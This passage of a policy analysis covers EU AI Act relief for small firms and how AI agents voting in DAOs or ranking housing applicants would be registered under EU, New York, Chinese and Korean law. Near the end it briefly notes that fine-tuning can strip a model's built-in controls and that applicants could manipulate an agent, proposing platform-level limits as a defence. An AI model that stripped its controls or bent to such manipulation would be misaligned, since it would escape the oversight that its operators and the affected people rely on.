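The cost is also largely fixed. Even at the highest estimate for its quality system, a competitor with 200 staff and a turnover of €30 million would spend €129,000 a year on the same product. This is 0.4% of its turnover, compared with 6.8% for the ten-person firm. A quality system also covers later products, which helps the larger company more because it is more likely to have several.

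### What happens at a size boundary

Relief for small firms can discourage them from growing. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws applied from the 50th employee, including the requirement for a works council and more expensive procedures for collective redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that French firms between 1995 and 2007 clustered just below 50 employees, and that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50.

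They built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and used the size of the cluster to estimate what the laws cost. They found that the laws acted like a tax of about 2.3% on labour. Some productive firms stayed too small, and others hired fewer people than they would have without the laws. Assuming wages adjust slowly, the estimated loss was 3.4% of GDP, and most of it fell on workers. Some firms in the cluster may have reported fewer staff than they had, which would make the real effect on growth smaller.

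The EU's size limits for AI should have a much weaker effect than France's 50-employee threshold. Major duties began at that threshold in France, while the AI Act's main duties apply from the first employee. A provider that hires its 250th employee loses the simplified quality rules and priority in national sandboxes, but becomes a small mid-cap and keeps most of the other relief. If this costs it as much as the halved quality system in the budget, about €48,000 a year, the loss is 0.4% of a €12.5 million payroll, about a sixth of the French figure. A firm loses SME status only after exceeding the limits for two accounting periods in a row.

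The maximum fine changes more abruptly. If the same firm has a turnover of €50 million, its maximum fine for a prohibited practice rises from €3.5 million to €35 million once it becomes a small mid-cap. This increase is unlikely to keep many firms small, because they can avoid the fine by not using a prohibited practice.

The EU created the small mid-cap class partly to soften what the Council of the European Union calls the "cliff-effect" of outgrowing the SME limits. Around 20% of small mid-caps had been SMEs three years earlier. In talks on other laws, some governments wanted to extend the class to companies with up to 1,000 staff and a turnover of €450 million, while others feared that this would dilute the support for SMEs. A higher limit helps companies that fall between the old limit and the new one, but companies that outgrow the new limit still lose the relief.

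The French result applies better to rules that exempt small firms completely. Colorado's abandoned exemption would also have ended when a firm hired its 50th employee, and the firm would then have needed a risk programme and impact assessments. But it could have avoided these duties by giving up the AI tool instead of the new employee, whereas an employer could hardly opt out of French labour law. A company that crosses California's revenue limit faces a larger increase in duties, because it also becomes subject to the state's wider privacy law.

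In the EU, firms are more likely to adjust their products to stay outside the definition of a high-risk use than to keep their staff numbers below a threshold. If the ten-person firm removed the ranking feature and sold software that only reformats applications, it could probably rely on the exception for narrow procedural tasks and avoid nearly all of the costs in the budget. Some applicants would be spared a bad ranking tool, but employers would lose any good ones that small firms might have built. Data on company size would not show this change, because the firm would still have ten employees.

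### Whether the relief is too thin

ACT welcomes the new form and the later deadlines but argues that a delay does not reduce the eventual cost of compliance. It wanted more templates and practical tools. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that complicated and uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time. For quality management, the budget supports both arguments, at least until the Commission's guidelines show how much a small firm can leave out.

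The usual reply is that a small firm's system can do as much harm as a large one's. Renda and colleagues found that the risks of AI depend heavily on the context and the specific use. If the ten-person firm sells its tool to 300 employers that each receive 400 applications a year, the tool ranks 120,000 applications a year. A bank with 20,000 staff might use its own tool on 12,000. The harm to an applicant whom a biased tool rejects doesn't depend on the size of the firm that made it. Headcount may also become a poorer guide to a firm's reach as AI agents let a few people run services that once needed a large staff.

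This is a strong argument against exempting small providers from testing for bias or managing risks, but a weaker one against simplifying their paperwork. A ten-person firm in which everybody knows who changed the software needs fewer written procedures than a company with ten departments. The amended Act makes roughly this distinction by scaling quality management to a firm's size while requiring the same level of protection. In practice, testing and paperwork are harder to separate, because documents are often an authority's only evidence of whether a firm did the tests.

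If high costs drive small providers out, employers will mostly buy from larger ones. Job applicants would benefit only if the larger providers' tools were fairer, and a flaw in a dominant product would affect more people. Public help with compliance avoids some of this conflict because it lowers costs without lowering standards. If the Commission spent €2 million on a template quality system for hiring software and 200 firms used it, that would be €10,000 per firm, about a twentieth of the lowest estimate for building one alone. Each firm would still have to adapt the template to its own product and follow it.

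## AI agents that take part in governing: who must register them, and under which rule

One person can build a governance agent and run it with votes that other people have delegated, so the operator's headcount is a poor guide to the agent's influence. The EU, New York, China and South Korea have no separate register for such agents, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on how their AI laws apply to one. Applying them therefore requires interpretation, starting with what each agent actually decides.

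### Voting agents and a virtual minister

Most documented cases of AI agents taking part in governing come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO use digital tokens to vote on proposals, such as spending money from a shared treasury, and programs on a blockchain often carry out the result. A member can delegate votes to somebody else, who can use an AI agent to cast them.

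AI agents that take part in governing are rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of projects that combine blockchains with agents, found 750 projects with a usable description. Of these descriptions, 91 mentioned governance, DAOs, voting or proposals, and only 10 described agents taking part in governance. The survey did not use voting records, so the number of agents that actually vote may be even lower.

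Cybergov, an AI system, voted on proposals on the Polkadot network. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim applied for votes from a foundation that delegates them to selected representatives, and offered to act only as the operator of an AI system. Three language models read each proposal with different priorities: long-term growth, the health of the treasury, and security. The system votes yes or no if at least two of them agree, and otherwise abstains. According to *Cybergov V0*, the developer's technical account, nobody intervenes from when the system fetches a proposal until it publishes its reasons. The developer could tamper with what the models read, but the system publishes a digital fingerprint of the inputs and outputs with each vote, so others could detect it.

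The account compares the three models to a small jury. If each model judges 60% of proposals correctly and they err independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The gain is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when all three read the same prepared text.

Cybergov decides how one delegate votes but cannot pass a proposal by itself. Blockchain News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices Vote Delegation Program* reports that the foundation was ending the programme with the group of delegates Karim had applied to join. The agent may therefore have since lost most of its votes.

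On Arbitrum, another blockchain network, members took voting power back from AI agents. In September 2024 the DAO delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens for a year to a voting pool meant to give small token holders a voice. The pool's operator, Event Horizon, then gave each voter an AI "consul". Event Horizon says that voters tell the consul what they want in general terms, and it represents those interests until told otherwise. L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the pool, pointed out that the DAO had never approved this change. By then the pool was the 19th largest delegate. *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the forum thread on L2BEAT's proposal, records that members voted to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB and that the other 6.9 million were being returned to the treasury.

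Other examples are plans or simulations. *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* proposed five AI delegates with 1 million ARB each, and a contest among token holders to choose the instructions for three of them. House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* describes the NEAR network's AI delegates as still in development. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent voted on past proposals and matched the real outcomes about 93% of the time. That is less impressive if most of the proposals passed, because a program that always voted yes would also score well.

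A voting agent's influence depends on whose votes it casts. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest delegate held a median of 42% of voting power across 52 DAOs. A delegate with that share outvotes everyone else combined when less than about 72% of the remaining votes are cast. An agent casting that delegate's votes could decide most proposals alone.

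Albania's virtual minister, Diella, decides much less than its title suggests. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it in September 2025 as the world's first virtual minister and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September under which Rama personally "assumes responsibility" for the virtual ministry. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions on its own.

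The government's plans are also more modest than Diella's title. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account of Albania's new procurement system, describes AI that supports every step while people still make the decisions. In it, Rama says Diella is still being prepared for the work. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* says the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, which would make little sense if Diella were already awarding contracts.

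IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders. The investigation is continuing, and Diella's own development is not among the tenders in question. The case still shows a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible agent. Whoever controls the agent's instructions and data can influence its decisions, so some of the corruption risk moves from the official to the agent's operator.

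There is little evidence on agents in other public bodies. Many authorities have been automating decisions for years, but mostly with software that applies fixed rules. German administrative law, for example, allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion. An agent that weighs one family's need for a flat against another's would hardly meet that second condition, because the weighing involves discretion.

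### Who answers for an organisation with no legal form

Many DAOs have no company or registered association behind them, so it is unclear who would register their agents. American courts have faced a similar question about who is legally responsible for a DAO.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued Ooki DAO over an illegal trading platform. According to CFTC (2023), the judge held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, fined it $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading and registering. The order also required web hosts to take down the DAO's site, a step that could work even if nobody paid the fine.

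Matsumura and Hopkins explain in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that the court treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, partly because token holders controlled the trading software by voting. The DAO never appeared in court. The judge had let the CFTC serve the DAO by posting the legal papers on its discussion forum.

The second case concerns Lido DAO, whose service pools people's ether, a digital currency, and uses it to help validate transactions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and several venture capital firms. The court refused to dismiss the case because the alleged facts could make Lido a general partnership under California law. Partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. The firms that had allegedly taken an active role in management, or meant to, remained defendants, but the court dismissed the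 claims against one firm because the investor had not adequately alleged its involvement.

Neither ruling settles much. The judge in the Ooki DAO case heard only one side because nobody defended the DAO. The Lido decision concerned only whether the case could go ahead, and *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* notes that the investor's claim may still fail. Matsumura and Hopkins overstate the decision by calling it a finding that the investors were partners.

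But the Lido court also rejected the argument that the DAO was only autonomous software. Members are likely to make much the same argument about AI agents by saying "the agent decided, not me." A court would probably reject that too, because people set up and control the software. Voting through an agent might even increase a member's risk, because someone whose agent votes on every proposal looks more active in management than someone who never votes.

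The EU's AI Act is less vulnerable to this argument because its definitions of provider and deployer cover individuals, companies, public authorities and any "other body". A DAO with no legal form could count as one. An authority would still need somebody to fine, and national law would determine whether it could pursue the members.

The authority would often not need to take that step, because the agent's operator is easier to find than the DAO. Cybergov's developer applied openly for the delegated votes, runs the system and controls its keys. Under the Act's definitions, the developer would probably be both provider and deployer. The foundation delegated its votes but had no control over the system, so it is less clearly a deployer.

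### Model, system or running copy

Suppose a company offers a voting agent to 200 members of a DAO, and each member gives it different instructions. The company has built one system from one model, and that system runs in 200 copies. A member of the public counting the agents that vote in the DAO would find 200, but existing registers would show one entry at most.

The EU's procedures cover systems and models, China's filing covers services, and New York's register covers large developers. None of them records the number of copies of a system, so none would show that one system was casting votes for 200 people or that a delegate had replaced its human staff with a copy.

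Counting systems rather than copies works for product safety, because 200 copies of a faulty ranking tool share the fault, but it suits voting agents less well because their instructions can matter more than their software. In the Arbitrum proposal with the contest, two agents built on the same model could vote in opposite ways because token holders had chosen different instructions for them. The company that built the agents would still be their provider under the AI Act, while the contest's winner, who in effect determined how an agent voted, would probably have no legal role.

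A system can also change while its name stays the same. Cybergov's design lets the developer replace any of the three models with little change to the code. For a high-risk system in the EU, such a replacement could require a new assessment. A register entry that gives only the system's trade name would not show that a model had been replaced.

### When members give an agent a new task

In the EU, whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and most of what DAOs vote on is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The table gives the likely classification of some typical tasks, based on the wording of that list.

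| What the agent does | Likely to be on the EU's high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Votes on how a DAO spends its treasury | No |
| Ranks companies that bid for a public contract | No |
| Decides whether a post broke a community's rules | No, in most cases |
| Settles a legal dispute between members | Possibly, as alternative dispute resolution |
| Decides whether to renew a contributor's contract | Probably, as a decision about a working relationship |
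| Judges who qualifies for public assistance, for a public authority | Yes |
| Advises citizens how to vote in a public referendum | Yes |

The second row means that a version of Diella that actually awarded contracts would probably not have to be registered in the EU database if Albania were a member state. The list mostly protects individuals in areas such as work, education and benefits, and bidders for public contracts are usually companies. The list also does not address corruption in procurement, which can cost the public a lot of money.

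An agent can move to a lower row of this table during a conversation. A DAO might start with an agent that summarises proposals, later let it vote, and then ask it which of 30 paid contributors to keep. The third task probably makes it a high-risk system. Under Article 25, whoever gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the members voted to give the agent this task, the DAO would be the new provider, which raises the difficulties described above. The provider could instead be a single administrator who typed the request without asking anyone.

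A new provider is harder to identify when nobody gives the agent a specific instruction. An agent that represents a member's interests "until told otherwise" might start voting on contributors' contracts because such a proposal came up. The member did not change the agent's purpose, and its supplier may have described that purpose broadly enough to cover any use. The supplier would then have difficulty arguing that it never intended the high-risk use.

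The simplest protection is to keep a written list of what the agent may do and have one person check each addition against Annex III. A supplier can protect itself by excluding the Annex III uses in its instructions and blocking them in the software. Blocking is stronger evidence of the supplier's intent than the instructions are, especially if its advertising promises an agent that can handle any decision.

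### Members in many countries

A DAO's members may live in 30 different countries, and their token accounts need not show which ones. The EU's AI Act covers providers who supply AI systems in the EU, deployers located there, and providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU.

A voting agent's output is its vote. If the vote helps award a grant to an applicant in Lisbon, there is a good argument that the output is used in the Union. If the vote changes a setting in software that runs worldwide, the same reasoning would bring nearly every such vote under EU law. Courts may look for a closer connection to the Union, but the Act does not define one.

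The Ooki court found several connections with the United States. People there could use the trading software, some token holders lived there and voted from there, and the founders of the DAO's predecessor had promoted the software there. If other courts reason the same way, a few active members could be enough to bring a DAO before the courts of their country.

The reach of South Korea's law also depends on where an AI system has effects, and that of China's rules on generative AI depends on where the public using the service is. An operator could therefore start by listing the places where its agent makes decisions about identifiable people and the place where it runs the agent. This will not settle every case, but it is more practical than trying to locate thousands of pseudonymous token holders.

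### What training compute says about an agent's power

An agent's voting power has little connection to the training compute of its model. The Arbitrum vote cut the pool's delegated votes by 98.6% without changing its models' training compute, so a frontier law would have treated the agents the same way before and after.

An agent's power depends on what people let it do, such as voting, paying money or excluding members. A ten-line program that always votes yes needs no training, but with 42% of a DAO's votes it would have more power there than the most advanced model with 1%. Ansari argues that an agent's capability lies as much in the tools and memory around the model as in the model itself. Cybergov's developer needed only 10 to 15 hours to turn existing models into a voting system.

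Training compute is somewhat relevant. A more capable model may be better at persuading other voters or finding loopholes in the rules, and members may trust it more and so give it more authority. These are reasons for a developer to test the model. But training compute does not identify which agents control other people's money or homes, and the model's developer usually does not know either.

### A housing cooperative in four jurisdictions

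A hypothetical housing cooperative with 12 staff receives 900 requests a year for 60 vacant flats. It fine-tunes a model with downloadable parameters and uses it to rank the requests, draft changes to the house rules, and cast votes at general meetings for absent members. Staff normally follow the ranking. The fine-tuning is far too small to make the cooperative the provider of a new general-purpose model in the EU or a frontier developer in New York.

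The results below are an interpretation of the statutes, as no authority seems to have decided a case like this one.

| Place | Likely result | Main reason | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No registration | The list covers public assistance, not private housing | Whether the ranking assesses creditworthiness |
| New York | No registration | The cooperative is not a frontier developer | Whether an agent can validly cast a proxy vote |
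| China | No filing while only staff use the tool | The rules cover services for the public | Whether applicants who use it directly are "the public" |
| South Korea | No registration, but possibly high-impact duties | Ranking can significantly affect people's rights | Whether the cooperative "provides" AI |

In the EU, Annex III covers systems that judge eligibility for essential public assistance only if they are used by a public authority or on its behalf. This entry therefore doesn't cover a system that a private cooperative uses to let its own flats, even though such decisions can greatly affect a person. Annex III probably doesn't cover the vote at the general meeting either, since "elections or referenda" probably means public ones.

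It is unclear whether assessing applicants' finances would make the tool high-risk. Annex III also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and it does not limit this to banks. If the model ranks applicants by how likely they are to fall behind with the rent, the tool could be high-risk from 2 December 2027. The cooperative would then have to register it and carry out a conformity assessment. The cooperative could lower this risk by replacing the model's prediction with a fixed rule, such as requiring income of at least three times the rent. Ordinary software can apply such a rule, and software that only applies rules written by people is generally not an AI system under the Act.

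In this case, data protection law protects applicants in the EU more than the AI Act does. It restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on it. The cooperative's staff normally follow the ranking, so the restriction may apply even if they look briefly at the list before signing.

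The proxy votes raise a problem first under company and cooperative law, and then under AI law. New York's Business Corporation Law, which governs many housing cooperatives in the state, lets a shareholder authorise "another person" to vote as a proxy. An AI agent is not a person, so an employee would have to hold the proxies and use the agent as an adviser or tool. In Germany, one person may represent no more than two members at a cooperative's general meeting, so an agent could not lawfully vote for 100 absent members through one employee.

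The cooperative falls outside New York's frontier AI law but must still comply with housing discrimination law. If the ranking puts families with children at the bottom, the cooperative cannot defend itself by saying that software produced the list.

In China, the cooperative needs no filing as long as only its staff use the tool. If it puts the tool on its website so that applicants can ask about their chances, it may be offering a generative service to the public, though a cooperative open only to existing members could argue that its members are not the public. Because the cooperative has changed the model, the lighter local registration might not be available. It would then have to go through the full tests, which would be out of proportion for an office of 12. Chinese data protection law also gives applicants the right to an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them,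 and the right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

In South Korea, ranking housing requests could reasonably count as high-impact, like the hiring and loan decisions the law names. But the cooperative could argue, like the bank in Kang Ji-won's example, that it provides flats and not AI. An organisation with no lawyer on staff would be sensible to ask the ministry to confirm the tool's status.

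### The same agent with one fact changed

#### A city runs it

Suppose a city's housing office builds the same tool and uses it to allocate subsidised flats. In the EU, the ranking would very likely be high-risk, because a public authority would be using it to judge who gets public assistance. The Act's recitals give housing assistance as an example. The city would have to register twice, as the provider and as a public deployer, and assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights. If the tool is already in service when the rules start in December 2027, the city would normally have until August 2030 to comply.

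The city could still argue that it uses the tool only to order the waiting list after staff have checked who is eligible. That argument seems weak when 900 people apply for 60 flats, since those at the bottom of the list won't get one.

The two cases may differ only in the landlord, with the same applicants, flats and software. The distinction makes some sense because people who depend on public housing often have nowhere else to go, but someone rejected by a cooperative in a city with hardly any vacant flats is in much the same position. The cooperative would also be treated like the city if it allocated flats on the city's behalf, so it has to check its contracts with the city carefully.

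South Korea's high-impact list explicitly includes decisions by public bodies, so it covers the city more clearly than the cooperative. New York's frontier law still does not apply, but New York City has required its agencies since 2022 to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, and a tool for allocating flats would very likely be covered. China's rules still depend mainly on whether the public can use the service.

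#### It only advises

If staff make every decision and use the ranking only as advice, the cooperative's position in the EU hardly changes, because its tool was already not on the list. The change also helps the city little, because its tool uses personal data to rank people. This is profiling, so the city cannot use the exception for systems that only prepare or support a decision.

Limiting an agent to advice makes the most difference under data protection law, provided that staff really make the decisions. They plausibly do if they overrule the agent's ranking in one case out of five and can explain why, but if they overrule it only once in 900 cases, the agent is in practice making the decisions.

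An agent that only advises people how to vote avoids the proxy problem, because a person casts the vote. Nobody can appoint an agent to vote in a public referendum, but a system meant to influence how people vote in one is on the EU's list of high-risk systems. An agent that tells a cooperative's members how to vote on a new bicycle shed is very unlikely to be covered.

#### It serves a million users

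The cooperative would have to offer its tool to other landlords to reach a million users. Reaching that number would not by itself change its obligations under the EU's high-risk rules or New York's frontier law. In the EU, the type of customer would matter more than the number of users. If one of the landlords were a city that used the tool to allocate public housing, the cooperative would be selling a high-risk system and would need to register it, even if its other 500 customers were private.

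In China, if applicants used the agent directly, it would clearly be a service for the public and the cooperative would need to file it. In South Korea, a foreign supplier with a million daily users would have to appoint a local representative, but a Korean cooperative would not. Although the agent would affect over a thousand times as many applicants as before, its training compute would be the same and most of the rules would treat it no differently.

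### Four proposed remedies and their costs

The costs below are illustrative figures for the original cooperative and assume that staff time costs €50 an hour. Nobody seems to have published real figures for governance agents.

#### Agent identifiers

An identifier gives each agent, or each running copy, its own number so that others can recognise its actions. China's advisory standards of July 2026 describe identity codes for agents. On a blockchain, every vote comes from an account with a public address, so others can already recognise votes from the same account. The address does not show whether an AI system controls the account, but Cybergov disclosed this voluntarily by publishing evidence with each vote.

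Setting up the identifier would take the cooperative a day and maintaining the log would take an hour a month, at a cost of about €1,000 in the first year. In a dispute, the log would show which version of the agent ranked an applicant. But an identifier does not show who is responsible for an agent. An operator can also create a thousand new agents in minutes, and a dishonest operator will not mark its agents.

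#### A named responsible person

A rule could require every governance agent to have a person who is responsible for it and has the power to switch it off. Albania's decree does this for Diella, at least formally, and Karim took on the role for Cybergov. An applicant who thinks an agent's ranking is wrong would then know whom to ask.

If a manager at the cooperative spent two hours a week on this, it would cost €5,200 a year, but much of the work is supervision that a careful cooperative would do anyway. A DAO may have more trouble finding someone to take responsibility for its agent. As Matsumura and Hopkins note, nobody has a legal incentive to appear in court for a DAO and risk personal liability, and volunteering for this role carries a similar risk.

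A DAO can reduce that risk by adopting a legal form. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and since 2024 larger ones have been able to become a type of non-profit association. Matsumura and Hopkins also recommend insurance, though their law firm developed such a policy and so has an interest in the advice. For a DAO with a few hundred dollars in its treasury, even modest legal fees could exceed what the agent is worth.

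#### A register by use

Legislators could add governance uses, such as allocating homes, excluding members or awarding public contracts, to the EU's list of high-risk uses. But those uses would then carry all the high-risk duties, not just registration. Filling in the registration form might take the cooperative a day and a half in the first year, at a cost of €600, but building a quality management system from nothing could cost it hundreds of thousands of euros.

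A register without the other duties would be much cheaper. The operator would enter what the agent decides, who is responsible for it, and how to challenge a decision. The Netherlands has had a public algorithm register for government bodies since 2022, so a register can exist without product rules. Private cooperatives and DAOs would be more numerous and harder to find than government bodies, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to register. Even so, if an AI agent refused someone a flat, an entry like this would probably be more useful to them than a notification about a model's training compute.

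#### Thresholds on agents, votes or money

An operator can easily avoid a threshold on the number of agents by combining 200 copies into one or splitting one into 200. Such a threshold would also fail to measure influence, because 200 agents with one vote each have less influence than a single agent with 42% of the votes.

A threshold on the money an agent controls is better for DAO treasuries, because anyone can look up the amounts. It would need to count the money held by all agents under common control together, as the frontier laws do with the revenue of affiliated companies. But it would miss the housing cooperative, whose agent handles no money. If the 60 flats each rent for €300 a month less than others nearby, that agent distributes a benefit worth €216,000 a year.

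*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a cap on the share of votes that AI agents may hold, and finds that no current DAO enforces one. The cap would work better as a share of the votes cast in each ballot than as a share of all votes. If agents held 10% of all votes and used them all in a ballot with 20% turnout, they would cast half the votes.

A cap also requires knowing which votes come from agents. A vote that a member copies by hand from an agent's recommendation looks the same as one the member has thought about, so a strict cap might lead people to hide their use of agents. For the cooperative, counting the agent's votes would take perhaps an hour a month, or €600 a year. A limit on proxies like Germany's applies to every representative, so it achieves much the same without anyone having to detect AI.

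Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. A cooperative that wants to limit its agent to two votes should therefore set that limit in the voting software, not in the agent's instructions. It should likewise limit spending through the bank account, because that limit still works if the agent misunderstands its instructions or an applicant manipulates it.
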